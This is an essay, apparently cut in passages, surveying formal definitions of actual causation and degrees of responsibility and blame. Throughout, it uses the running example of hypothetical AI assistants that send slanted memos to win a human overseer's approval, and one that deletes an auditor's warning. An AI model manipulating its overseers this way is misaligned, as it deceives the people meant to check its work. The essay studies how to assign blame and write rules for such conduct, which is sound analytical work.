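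Overdetermination also shares its equations with a case that people judge differently. In a story that Hitchcock adapted from Eric Hiddleston, Assassin decides at the last minute not to poison Victim's coffee. Bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote, and Victim survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival, since there was nothing for it to neutralize. But Victim survives (O) if Assassin holds back (A) or Bodyguard adds the antidote (B), so the equation is O = A ∨ B, with A and B both 1. The antidote is a cause under the 2005 definition and part of a cause under the 2015 definition. A monitoring system that blocks a command channel on a day when no AI system tries to misuse it is in Bodyguard's position. If its operator claims that it prevented an attack, the equations support that claim as much as they support blaming the two slanted memos.

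Halpern and Hitchcock (2015), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, respond by adding a ranking of situations by how normal they are. A situation is an assignment of values to all the variables that have equations, and it need not obey those equations. Some pairs of situations may be incomparable. The 2005 definition of cause changes only in (a), which now also requires the situation used as a witness to be at least as normal as the actual one. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that when people imagine how events could have gone differently, they tend to change what was exceptional rather than what was routine.

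This separates the doubles. For the antidote to matter, Assassin must poison the coffee and Bodyguard must do nothing. Poisonings are abnormal, so this situation is not at least as normal as the actual one, and the antidote is not a cause. In the witness for the switch version, the assistant chooses the second memo and the overseer doesn't see it. This violates an equation for no reason, which makes the situation less normal than what happened. In the witness for early preemption, neither assistant sends a slanted memo. This also violates an equation, under which B would step in, but a norm against assistants sending slanted memos would give us a reason to count the situation as normal anyway.

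The ranking can also be used to grade causes by the most normal witness for each. This helps to explain an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser that *Graded Causation and Defaults* describes. A professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and later the receptionist has none left for an important message. Only administrative assistants are allowed to take pens. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants' agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged +2.2, and they tended to disagree that the assistant did. The pens ran out because both people took one, so each act is a but-for cause. But a situation in which the professor obeys the rule is more normal than one in which only the professor takes a pen, so the professor's act gets the higher grade.

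Grading ranks the two assistants equally in the overdetermined version because A's witness and B's witness are the same situation, in which neither sends a memo. The assistants would rank equally even if only one had permission to argue for the proposal.

*Causal Models and Default* (Nappo, 2016) criticizes the arguments for this supplement to the equations, and *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn, 2016) notes that Halpern himself has questioned whether some of the supposed counterexamples are genuine. A richer model can often handle the same cases. In the antidote story, for example, we could add a variable for whether the antidote neutralized any poison. But the 2015 definition doesn't remove the need for a ranking, since Halpern appeals to normality to deny that Bodyguard is even part of a cause.

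### Who sets the norm for an AI adviser?

"Normal" can mean what usually happens, what morality, law or an institution's policy requires, or how something is supposed to function. Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, acknowledge that relying on normality makes a model harder to justify, because the modeler must defend the defaults as well as the variables and equations. They don't regard the result as arbitrary, because the world determines which equations are correct once someone has chosen the variables, and a lawyer who relies on a default in court has to argue for it. On their view, judgments of actual causation depend on norms, but facts about what would happen under an intervention do not.

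For AI advisers, the statistical sense of "normal" gives bad results. Suppose that most deployed assistants slant their memos. In the overdetermined version, the witness in which neither assistant sends one is then less normal than what actually happened, so neither memo is a cause of the approval. In early preemption, if B can be relied on to slant, its silence is abnormal, so A's memo doesn't count as a cause either. One company may run a very large number of copies of the same model, and its product then largely determines what is statistically normal.

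*Graded Causation and Defaults* discusses a human version of this problem, which it credits to Livengood. A neighbor who is known to be unreliable promises to water some flowers and doesn't, and the flowers die. Can people avoid responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence? Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that the neighbor is no less to blame morally, but that observers would see the neighbor as less of a cause and assign part of the causal responsibility to the homeowner who chose such a helper. Observers might also assign part of the causal responsibility to an overseer who keeps using an assistant known to slant its memos.

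A written standard seems preferable, provided that someone other than the system's developer has a say in it and it is fixed before the events in dispute. But if the standard says only that an adviser must not cause improper approvals, the definition becomes circular, because we need the norm to decide what the adviser caused and need to know what it caused to decide whether it broke the norm. A standard about the memo itself, such as a duty to include the main evidence against a proposal, avoids this circularity. Hitchcock and Knobe have argued that judgments of actual causation serve to identify good targets for corrective intervention, and a developer who learns that an assistant left out contrary evidence at least knows what to correct.

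### The cost of finding a cause

The approval case is small enough to check every possible witness by hand, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of variables. Suppose a log contains twenty yes-or-no variables besides the suspected cause. Under the 2015 definition, a naive search has to try about a million (2²⁰) sets of variables to hold fixed. Under the 2005 definition, each variable can go into Z, or into W with the value 0 or 1, which gives about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) combinations. For each combination that satisfies (a), the search may have to check another million combinations of subsets to establish (b).

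A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly verify a "yes" answer given the right evidence. Deciding whether a single event is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The witness serves as the evidence. To prove hardness, Halpern translates any logical formula ψ with variables X₁ to Xₙ into a causal model. Each of these variables copies the value of another variable, X₀, the outcome is Y = X₀ ∧ ψ, and every variable is actually 0. To show that X₀ = 0 caused Y = 0, we set X₀ to 1 and choose which of the other variables to hold at 0 while the rest change to 1. Y becomes 1 exactly when our choice makes ψ true, so a fast general method for identifying causes would also solve the satisfiability problem, for which no fast general method is known.

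If the candidate contains several events, AC3 requires us to show also that no smaller set would do. The problem is then complete for D₁ᴾ, a class that combines an NP condition with a co-NP condition. It is harder under the older definitions, because verifying even a single witness means checking all the subsets in (b). Under the 2001 definition, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Under the 2005 definition, it is complete for D₂ᴾ, the corresponding combined class, because causes sometimes consist of several events. Halpern and Pearl had believed that they never did, but this is true only of the 2001 version.

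These are worst-case results, and many real models may be much easier. Still, they mean that someone investigating a long exchange among many AI agents can't expect one method to find the causes quickly every time. They also mean that, of the three definitions, the 2015 one is the best to try.

### Overseers who decide partly by chance

All the equations so far are deterministic, but a real overseer might approve a proposal one day and refuse the same proposal on another. The definitions need little change if we are only uncertain about the context or the right model. For that case, Halpern and Hitchcock's modeling paper is where they suggest assigning probabilities to the possible contexts and models, which gives a probability that the memo was a cause. If the overseer's decision process itself involves chance, the definition must be revised.

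A cause can lower the probability of its outcome, so we can't define a cause as whatever raised that probability. Fenton-Glynn gives an example in which two crime bosses each send a gunman to kill a police chief. The first gunman arrives sooner and kills him. Had he missed, guards would have taken the chief to safety before the second arrived. Suppose the overseer similarly reads A's memo first and nothing afterwards, but would read B's if A sent none. A's memo has a 50% chance of persuading the overseer, and B's would have had a 90% chance. By sending its memo, A lowered the probability of approval from 90% to 50%, but if the overseer approves, A's memo still caused the approval.

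Fenton-Glynn's extension keeps the Halpern–Pearl method of holding variables fixed and requires a cause to raise the probability of the outcome under those conditions. If B's memo stays unread, A's memo raises the probability of approval from 0 to 50%, so it is a cause. B's memo would raise the probability if A had sent nothing, but not once we return R_B to 0, so it is not a cause, for the same reason as before.

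### Causation without causal models

The most recent version of the approach does not need structural equations. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) defines actual cause for any framework that determines which counterfactual statements are true. Under this definition, α is a cause of β if both are true, if there is some true statement τ such that β would have been false had α been false and τ still true, and if no weaker statement could replace α. For example, τ can state that certain variables keep their actual values. If τ is limited to statements of this kind, the definition agrees with the 2015 one in causal models. But the new definition also applies to statements about beliefs, to causes of the form "A or B", and to counterfactuals inside other counterfactuals.

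The verdicts now depend on which statements are permitted, where before they depended on the limits on witnesses. In the preempted version of the approval case, the statement "the overseer left at least one memo unread" is true. If τ may be this "either-or" statement, we can satisfy it by supposing that both memos went unread, and B's unread memo becomes a cause of the approval. If τ may be any "either-or" statement, every true statement becomes a cause of every other.

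One of Halpern and Pass's examples is directly relevant to language models. Bob is in a room with a bomb that a secret 100-digit code would defuse. He runs away, and the bomb explodes. Under the older definitions, his running away caused the explosion, because entering the right code was one of his alternatives. Under the new definition, with a suitable restriction on τ, the answer depends on what he would have entered if he had stayed, so his running away is a cause if he knew the code and probably not if he didn't. Halpern and Pass find this more reasonable, although they think the older answer is better when the code has only one digit.

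An assistant that writes text has far more options than Bob. Some of the memos it could have written would surely have led the overseer to refuse. If the causal model includes every possible text as a value of the assistant's variable, then even a completely honest memo is a but-for cause of the approval, and therefore a cause under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions. A rule based on these definitions must either restrict the alternatives or, as in Halpern and Pass's approach, depend on what the assistant would have written instead.

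The new framework also allows backtracking, which structural models do not. This could matter when the two assistants are copies of one model. In a structural model, an intervention that silences A leaves B's memo in place. But perhaps the most realistic way for A to have stayed silent is for the developer to have trained the model differently, in which case B would have stayed silent too and the overseer would have refused. Each memo in the overdetermined version would then be a but-for cause. However, the same reasoning makes B's memo a cause in the preempted version, where the overseer never opened it. Halpern and Pass get this result for Billy's rock by supposing that if he had not thrown, Suzy would not have thrown either. They can block it by including the actual context in τ, but for the two assistants this also removes the backtracking that made each overdetermining memo a but-for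 cause.

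## Definitions that ask what produced the outcome

The but-for test and the Halpern–Pearl definitions check whether the outcome changes when the candidate cause changes. In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright instead proposed the NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means that some group of conditions that actually held was sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without the cause. The cause still counts if another group was also sufficient.

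Several definitions of actual cause now build on this idea. They give the same answer when either of two memos would have won approval on its own, but different answers in cases involving backups or switches.

### The NESS test and its chains

Wright stated his test in terms of causal laws and was skeptical of attempts to express it in structural equations. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, replies that an equation can serve as a bundle of such laws. O = A ∨ B, for example, contains the laws "if A sends its memo, the overseer approves" and "if B sends its memo, the overseer approves". A set of values is sufficient for Y = y if Y's equation gives y whatever values the variables outside the set take. X = x is then a direct NESS cause of Y = y if there are other values W = w, possibly none, such that:

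1. X = x, W = w and Y = y are all true in the actual situation.
2. X = x and W = w together are sufficient for Y = y.
3. W = w alone is not sufficient for Y = y.

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) applies this to two assassins whose bullets reach the victim's heart at the same time. Each shot alone is sufficient for the death and the empty set is not, so each shot is a direct NESS cause. By the same reasoning, each memo causes the approval in the overdetermined version. The but-for test identifies no cause there, and the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition counts the memos as a cause only jointly.

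A direct NESS cause has to appear in the equation for the outcome. In the preempted version, A's memo affects the outcome through R_A, the overseer's reading of it, so A does not appear in the equation O = R_A ∨ R_B. Wright's full definition therefore counts X = x as a NESS cause of Y = y if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from one to the other. Here A = 1 is a direct NESS cause of R_A = 1, which is a direct NESS cause of O = 1, so A's memo caused the approval. No such chain starts at B, because the overseer's reading of A's memo was enough to leave B's unread, whatever B did.

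Unlike the Halpern–Pearl definitions, the chained test also avoids counting the loader as a cause of the death in the variant where the second gunman fires exactly when the first does not. The second gunman's shot was sufficient for the death, and the loaded gun was not a necessary part of any set of actual events sufficient for it.

However, a chain of direct NESS causes can include an event's failure to happen. Suppose the first assassin's bullet would have arrived first, but only the second assassin shoots. Let H₁ and H₂ represent whether each assassin's bullet hits, and V whether the victim dies, with H₁ = A₁, H₂ = A₂ ∧ ¬H₁ and V = H₁ ∨ H₂. A₁ = 0 is sufficient for H₁ = 0. H₁ = 0 and A₂ = 1 are together sufficient for H₂ = 1, but A₂ = 1 alone is not. H₂ = 1 is then sufficient for V = 1. Each step is direct NESS causation, so the first assassin's failure to shoot counts as a cause of the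 death. Beckers derives the same result for Suzy when she doesn't throw her rock, and calls it unacceptable. In the approval case, an assistant that declined to send a slanted memo would count as a cause of the approval that its colleague's memo then secured.

### Comparing the cause with its alternative

Beckers and Joost Vennekens added a counterfactual condition in papers from 2017 and 2018 to exclude such cases. X = x must be a NESS cause of the outcome, and X must have another value x′ that would not have been a NESS cause of it. The outcome may still occur under x′, as long as x′ contributes nothing to it. The 2018 paper also accounts for timing, but later comparisons mostly use the version without timing.

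Both memos are still causes in the overdetermined version. If A had sent nothing, B's memo alone would have won the approval, and A's silence would have contributed nothing. The first assassin's failure to shoot is no longer a cause, because shooting would also have been a NESS cause of the death. Unfortunately, the same reasoning excludes A's memo in the preempted version, even though that memo persuaded the overseer. A's silence would also have been a NESS cause of approval, because it would have led the overseer to read B's memo and approve.

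*Counterfactual dependency and actual causation in CP-logic and structural models* (Beckers and Vennekens, 2012) uses models that record the order in which causal mechanisms operated, which can fix this problem. To test whether A's memo caused the approval, we discard every mechanism that could still have operated but had not yet done so when the overseer approved. This removes the route from B's memo to approval. Without A's memo, nothing is then left to bring about the approval, so A's memo is a cause. The recorded order serves the same purpose as R_A and R_B.

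Beckers compares causal paths instead of using timing. Under the counterfactual NESS definition (CNESS), X = x must be a NESS cause of the outcome along some path, and X must have an alternative value x′ that would not have been a NESS cause of it along that path or any part of it. In the preempted version, A's memo works through R_A. A's silence would have worked through both R_A and R_B, and R_B is not on the memo's path, so the memo is a cause. If A actually stays silent, its silence is not a cause, because the path its memo would have taken is part of the path its silence took.

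Beckers and Vennekens proved that an event is a but-for cause exactly when it is a NESS cause of the outcome and some alternative would have been a NESS cause of a different outcome. Their own definition weakens the second condition, requiring only that some alternative would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome. CNESS weakens it further, requiring only that some alternative would not have been a NESS cause of that outcome by the same route. Every but-for cause is therefore a cause under all of these definitions.

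This helps with the case of the assistant that deletes an auditor's warning, because the approval depends on the deletion. A rule based on CNESS would forbid the deletion, and it would also forbid writing a slanted memo even when a colleague has another one ready.

CNESS has trouble with the switch. Choosing the first memo leads to approval through C1, and choosing the second would have led to it through C2. Because the routes differ, CNESS counts the choice as a cause. Early preemption has the same equations, so A's memo is a cause there too. But if A stays silent and B steps in, A's silence also counts as a cause, because it leads to approval through B, while a memo from A would have led to approval through R_A. This is the same result that Beckers set out to remove, now in a different model.

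### Models in which the overseer might do either

In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) sets the standard examples aside and proposes that the purpose of claims about actual causation is to help people learn and communicate causal models. In a nondeterministic causal model, an equation can allow several values, so an overseer who has read a memo may either approve or refuse.

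Under the new definition, X = x caused Y = y if, in some permitted simplification of the model, Y might have been different had X been different. We simplify a model by deleting an arrow between two variables and letting the second take any value it could have had for some value of the first. The deletion must leave the first variable with no influence on the second, even indirectly. If the original model is deterministic, the remaining variables must still guarantee what actually happened.

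For the preempted version, we can delete the arrow from R_B to O. The overseer then approves after reading A's memo and may approve or refuse otherwise. A's memo is a cause because the overseer might have refused without it. B's memo is not a cause, because every available simplification that changes anything for B also disconnects its memo from the approval. Both memos are causes in the overdetermined version, and the choice is a cause in the switch version. Under this definition, the loader in the variant is also not a cause, because without the second gunman's shot the remaining events would not guarantee the death.

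If the original model already contains chance, we may not need to delete anything. Suppose an overseer who has read at least one memo can approve or refuse. In the overdetermined version, the overseer approved after reading two memos and might have refused after reading only one, so each memo is a cause.

But the same goes for anything else with an arrow into the decision. Beckers describes two medical treatments, each of which sometimes works. A patient receives one and doesn't recover, but might have recovered on the other. The treatments could instead be two typefaces for the same memo. If the causal model has an arrow from the typeface to the decision, and the overseer might have refused with either typeface, then the typeface was a cause of the approval. Because the definition doesn't use probabilities, it counts a typeface that makes no difference to the odds of approval as a cause,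 just as it does a persuasive argument. Beckers leaves a probabilistic version for future work.

### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, try to accept preempting causes and reject switches using only the equations and actual values. X = x causes Y = y if X has an alternative value x′ that satisfies three conditions:

- C1, dependence: The outcome changes if we set X to x′ and some other variables W to suitable values. W may include only variables that changing X to x′ would leave as they are. No smaller part of X and W may be enough to change the outcome.
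- C2, production: A path of arrows leads from X to Y outside W. Every variable between them changes under this intervention and is itself a cause of Y = y by the same definition.
- C3, asymmetry: If X had been x′, then X = x′ would not have satisfied C1 and C2 for the same outcome.

In the overdetermined version, B does not depend on A, so we can set both to 0, in which case the overseer refuses. A's memo has a direct arrow to the approval, which satisfies C2. A's silence would not have satisfied C1, because once we set A back to 1, the overseer approves whatever B does. A's memo is therefore a cause, and so is B's.

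The same witness, B = 0, works in the preempted version, where the path runs through R_A, which changes from 1 to 0 and is itself a cause. B's memo fails condition C2 because its path runs through R_B, which is 0 with or without the memo. In the switch version, the variables C1 and C2 both change with S, so we may hold nothing fixed. Changing S alone leaves the approval in place, so the choice of memo is not a cause.

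The table compares the verdicts. Its fourth column covers the situation in which A stays silent and the overseer approves after reading B's memo.

| Definition | Overdetermined, A = 1 | Preempted, A = 1 | Preempted model, but A = 0 | Switch, S = 1, and early preemption, A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained NESS | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens, without timing | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
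| CNESS | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| Beckers's nondeterministic definition | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| Productive actual causation | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2015 | Part of a joint cause | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |

Lee and Bareinboim describe their definition, productive actual causation, as the first within structural causal models to classify switches, preemption and overdetermination correctly. They use "preemption" to mean late preemption, as in the story of Suzy and Billy. They acknowledge in an appendix that the definition matches most people's verdict on the switch but not on early preemption, which is in the same column as the switch.

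One of the appendix's two remedies is to define the outcome to include whose action brought it about. If O can be "approved on A's memo", "approved on B's memo" or "refused", then A's memo is a but-for cause of "approved on A's memo". But the same change also makes the switch a but-for cause of "approved on the first memo", so it does not distinguish the two cases.

The other remedy comes from the legal doctrine of *novus actus interveniens*, under which another person's voluntary act breaks a causal chain. If the modeler declares that B is a voluntary actor, we cut the arrows into B and fix it at its actual value of 0. The approval then depends on A's memo. This separates early preemption from the switch, but someone has to decide whether B is a voluntary actor or a mechanism. A script that sends a stored memo whenever A is silent looks like a mechanism. An agent that reads the situation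 and decides to step in is much harder to classify, and A's conduct is the same in both cases. A developer could also shield an assistant from a rule based on this definition by installing an automatic backup.

The definition also gives the wrong result for a variant of the loader story. In the original story, it does not count the loader as a cause, because preventing the second gunman's shot would have been enough to save the prisoner. In the variant, saving the prisoner takes both unloading the gun and making the first gunman fire, which satisfies C1. The model has a direct arrow from the loaded gun to the death, so C2 requires nothing more, and leaving the gun unloaded would not itself have satisfied C1. The definition therefore counts the loader as a cause of the death, a result that the plain NESS test avoids. This seems to me a more serious problem than a disputed switch for a definition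 that is supposed to track production, since nothing passed from the loaded gun to the prisoner.

Lee and Bareinboim give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of variables if the number of arrows into any variable and the length of the longest path are bounded. They tested it on random models with two values per variable. With at most three arrows into each variable, the median time for 20 variables was under a second. Their programs for the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition, the Beckers–Vennekens definition and CNESS exceeded a ten-second limit on models with more than about 12 variables. The speed advantage shrinks as variables gain more direct influences, which could matter for agents that all read one another's messages.

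### Deleting the overseer's reading from the model

Lee and Bareinboim also argue that whether a case is preemption or a switch depends on how we model it. Deleting R_A and R_B from the preempted version leaves O = A ∨ (B ∧ ¬A). They treat the backup as given, so B is fixed at 1 and the equation becomes O = A ∨ ¬A. The switch reduces to the same equation when we delete C1 and C2 and rename S as A. They conclude that any definition that excludes switches as causes must also exclude the preempting cause in this coarse model.

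That conclusion is correct but slightly misleading. O = A ∨ ¬A always gives 1, so even the definitions that accept switches find no cause in it. The result also depends on fixing B. If B remains a variable, the coarse model is the one for overdetermination. The same events can therefore give three different results under productive actual causation:

| Variables in the model | Equation for the approval | Causes of the approval |
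|---|---|---|
| A, B, R_A, R_B and O | O = R_A ∨ R_B | A's memo |
| A, B and O | O = A ∨ B | Both memos |
| A and O, with B fixed at 1 | O = A ∨ ¬A | Neither memo |

Only the first result matches what nearly everyone says about the case. Under the second, an assistant is to blame even though nobody read its memo, and under the third, the assistant that persuaded the overseer is blameless.

A more detailed description of the outcome can sometimes replace the missing variables. In an example from Lee and Bareinboim, Alice and then Bob write to a file server. If the server keeps the first file it receives, Alice alone causes the final content. If it keeps the last, Bob alone does, and if it merges the files, both do. The but-for test identifies the causes in all three cases because the content shows whose file survived. If the model records only whether the server holds some file, all three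 become cases of overdetermination. A shared document edited by AI agents would provide similar evidence, but an approval form with a single checkbox would not.

Halpern showed in 2016 that, under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, adding variables to a model can flip the verdict between "cause" and "not a cause" indefinitely, even when the new variables leave all the old counterfactuals unchanged. Lee and Bareinboim prove that, under their definition, the verdict in Halpern's construction eventually stops alternating and stays at "not a cause". Whether their definition gives stable verdicts in general is an open question.

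### Andreas and Günther's approach, and what switches can prove

Holger Andreas and Mario Günther start by forgetting part of what happened. They remove facts until the model no longer determines whether the cause or the effect occurred, then add the cause and check whether the effect follows. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, counts seven definitions in seven of their papers. In the latest, from 2025, C caused E if both occurred and we can keep some of the facts and equations so that:

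- what we keep settles neither C nor E, and keeping any further facts would settle at least one of them;
- adding C to the facts and equations we keep guarantees E;
- we keep the equations for everything downstream of C;
- any fact we drop about a variable neither upstream nor downstream of C is more deviant than its opposite, for example because it violates a norm.

In the overdetermined version, we drop all the facts and add only A's memo, which guarantees approval, so the memo is a cause. This is allowed because B's slanted memo violated a norm. In the switch version, the choice of memo is not a cause because the equations alone guarantee approval, so we cannot leave approval open. In early preemption, A's memo is not a cause for the same reason, unless we add a variable Q for B's readiness to step in, with B = Q ∧ ¬A. We can then keep the fact that B sent nothing and drop the fact that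 it was ready, which makes A's memo a cause.

Andreas and Günther present their latest definition as an account of "factual difference-making", in contrast to counterfactual accounts and to regularity accounts like Wright's. Beckers proves that it is equivalent to one of their own regularity definitions, from 2024. It is also equivalent to a counterfactual version, which tests whether the facts and equations we keep would not guarantee E if C had not occurred. Beckers accepts that definitions with the same verdicts can still differ in what they treat as basic, but argues that Andreas and Günther have not said what that difference is or why it should matter, and that their case against counterfactual accounts relies on verdicts.

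The other criticism concerns those verdicts. In several earlier papers, Andreas and Günther held that structure alone distinguishes early preemption from switches, and they faulted rival definitions for missing this. But a switch can also have an additional variable, such as whether the other track is usable, and since 2024 they have relied on deviance to handle such variants. Beckers objects with the example of a trainee surgeon who saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate. The structure is the same as when a trainee assassin kills someone while a supervisor stands ready to shoot. Yet on their definition the assassin's shot caused the death, while the surgeon's operation did not cause the patient to survive, because the supervising surgeon's readiness conforms to a norm and we may not drop it. Similarly, an assistant's slanted memo would cause an approval when another slanted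 memo was in reserve, but an honest memo would not when the reserve was honest too, which would be an odd way to decide which assistant deserves credit.

Beckers concludes that intuitions which their own proponents have revised can't serve as fixed, widely shared data for choosing a definition. This extends a doubt in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) that examples alone can produce agreement, because there are too many of them and too many intuitions about them. Beckers starts there instead from the idea of a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS) and works out what it could mean. Six notions of sufficiency and two of necessity give twelve definitions. One is equivalent to the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition, so NESS definitions and counterfactual ones aren't sharply distinct either.

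The doubt seems justified for elaborate variants but less so for the simplest cases. Andreas and Günther mostly kept their verdicts on the plain switch and standard early preemption, but changed their explanation of why the two differ. Beckers also reports that most philosophers do not regard switches as causes, and he is not neutral, since his CNESS and nondeterministic definitions both count switches as causes. Still, Lee and Bareinboim's main claim to improve on earlier definitions depends on rejecting switches as causes, so it is only as strong as the intuition against them.

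An assistant should be able both to obey and to break a rule about overseers, and checking for this does not rely on intuitions about lamps or trains. Suppose a rule forbids assistant A to cause an approval, and B will send a slanted memo if and only if A does not. Under CNESS, Beckers's nondeterministic definition and the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition, A causes the approval whether it sends its memo or stays silent, so it cannot obey the rule. Under the Beckers–Vennekens definition and productive actual causation, A causes the approval in neither case, so it cannot break the rule. If A can also warn the overseer about B, and the warning would lead to a refusal, then A can obey the rule. But A's silence then becomes a but-for cause of the approval, so the rule, which seemed to forbid persuasion, now requires A to warn the overseer.

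## Degrees of responsibility and blame

A slanted memo can cause an approval whether it was the overseer's only reason to approve or one of ten. Someone who sets penalties or decides which assistant to retrain first may want to distinguish these cases. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) replace the yes-or-no question of causation with a degree of responsibility from 0 to 1. The degree is lower when more things would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent.

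### Counting the changes

Degree of responsibility builds on the 2001 Halpern–Pearl definition of causation, which allows other variables to take new values when testing whether φ depends on X. If X = x is not a cause of φ, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, its degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change from their actual values before φ depends on X. A but-for cause requires no changes, so its degree is 1.

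Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with an eleven-voter election. If Mr. B wins 6–5, any one of the six people who voted for him could have changed the result alone, so each has degree 1. If he wins 11–0, five voters have to switch before any of the remaining six can decide the result, so k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. After a vote of 1001–0, each has degree 1/501.

In the overdetermined version of the approval case, each memo has degree 1/2, because removing the other memo makes it decisive. In the preempted version, B's unread memo has degree 0. A's memo has degree 1, because the witness holds R_B at its actual value of 0, and only changed values count toward k. But in this witness the overseer has only B's memo to read and doesn't read it, which contradicts the story. Chockler and Halpern let the modeler exclude such settings. If we exclude this one, we have to remove B's unread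 memo to make A's decisive, which lowers A's degree to 1/2.

The degree of responsibility can also describe how well a system tolerates faults. If a program has to satisfy a condition at least once and does so in three states, each state has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the condition could fail in any two of them without violating the program's specification. Chockler and Halpern remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

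### Blame as expected responsibility

The degree of responsibility depends on what actually happened, even if the agent could not have known it. The degree of blame depends on what the agent believed before acting. Suppose the agent considers several situations possible, each consisting of a model M and a context u, and assigns each a probability. Its degree of blame for setting X to x is its expected degree of responsibility, dr:

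Σ dr((M_{X←x}, u), X = x, φ) · Pr(M, u)

The sum runs over all the situations, and M_{X←x} is the model after the agent acts.

In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten excellent marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have degree 0. If they all think each rifle is equally likely to hold the live bullet, each marksman has degree of blame 1/10. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has the live bullet has degree of blame 1 and degree of responsibility 0.

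The formula doesn't specify whose beliefs to use. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and a patient dies from it. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 relative to what the doctor believed, but high relative to what the doctor should have known. It may be hard to establish what an AI assistant believed, so a standard based on what a competent assistant would have known seems more practical.

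The degree of blame can also change once people learn the outcome. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from Glenn Shafer, Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises a neighbor's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbor $300, so the expected harm from spraying is $30. Once the neighbor has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that the spray made the difference, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3, which suggests he owes $100. If he paid this every time the neighbor caught a cold, he would pay $30 on average, which equals the expected harm.

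If slanted memos raise the approval rate from 20% to 30% and never dissuade overseers who would otherwise have approved, a slanted memo that preceded an approval has a degree of blame of 1/3.

### The measure under the 2015 definition

The 2004 measure assumes that every cause is a single event, which is true only under the 2001 definition. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) extends the measure to the 2005 definition. Under the 2015 definition, a witness keeps variables at their actual values, so there are no changed values outside the cause to count. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) therefore uses 1/k, where k is now the number of variables in the joint cause plus the number held fixed, for the cause and witness that make k smallest. An event that is not part of any cause has degree 0.

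The vote examples give the same results. After an 11–0 vote, any six votes form a joint cause with nothing held fixed, so each voter still has a degree of responsibility of 1/6.

In the approval case, by contrast, A's memo has degree 1/2 in the overdetermined version because the joint cause contains two memos. It also has degree 1/2 in the preempted version, because the cause contains one variable and the witness holds R_B fixed. The choice of memo in the switch version has degree 1/2 for the same reason. The degree is therefore the same whether an assistant did all the persuading, shared it, or chose between two equally effective memos. Even the loader in Beckers's variant has degree 1/2, although nobody fired the gun he loaded.

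Agents that are not causes can still bear blame. In the river example, company B's 60 kilograms are not a cause if it takes 80 to kill the fish, but Halpern notes that B can bear some blame if it was unsure how much company A would dump. Suppose B thought A equally likely to dump 50 kilograms or 100. If A dumped 50, B's 60 would be needed to kill the fish and B's degree of responsibility would be 1, so its degree of blame is 1/2.

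Alechina and colleagues apply the measure to plans that several agents carry out together, such as a highway upgrade that misses its deadline. If a plan requires n tasks and nobody performs any of them, each omission has degree 1/n. The causal models for these plans contain no negations, so identifying causes takes polynomial time, though computing degrees of responsibility is still NP-complete. The preempted version of the approval case does contain a negation, because A's memo keeps B's from being read.

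### A five-member oversight board

Suppose the overseer is a five-person board that approves proposals by majority vote, and each member votes yes only if an assistant persuades them.

If one assistant persuades all five members, its degree of responsibility is 1, because all five would have refused without it. If five assistants each persuade one member, two of them would have to stay silent to make the vote 3–2 and each remaining assistant decisive, so k = 2 and each of the five has degree 1/3. The 2015 version gives the same result because any three of the assistants' actions form a joint cause.

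These five degrees add up to 5/3; the definition doesn't require them to add up to 1. The table shows how the sum depends on the margin, and the resulting penalties if each assistant receives 60 points multiplied by its degree.

| Assistants, each persuading one member | Vote | Degree of each | Sum of degrees | Penalty for each | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3–2 | 1 | 3 | 60 | 180 |
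| 4 | 4–1 | 1/2 | 2 | 30 | 120 |
| 5 | 5–0 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 20 | 100 |

Under this scheme, three assistants that have already persuaded a majority can halve their penalties by recruiting a fourth. A company that runs all the assistants and pays all the penalties also pays less in total if it adds more assistants. This is a bad incentive because the extra assistants make the approval more secure: a 5–0 approval would have survived the failure of any two assistants.

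A rule to investigate any agent with a degree of responsibility above 1/2 would catch an assistant that persuaded all five members, but miss five assistants that persuaded one member each. If these five are copies of one model, the result depends on whether the modeler represents them as one variable or five.

### Dividing a fixed total

One could instead decide on the total first and then divide it among the agents. The best-known method is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. If the assistants fall silent one at a time in a random order, an assistant's Shapley value is the probability that its silence changes the approval to a refusal. After a 5–0 vote, the third assistant to fall silent always makes this change, and each assistant is equally likely to be third, so each has a share of 1/5.

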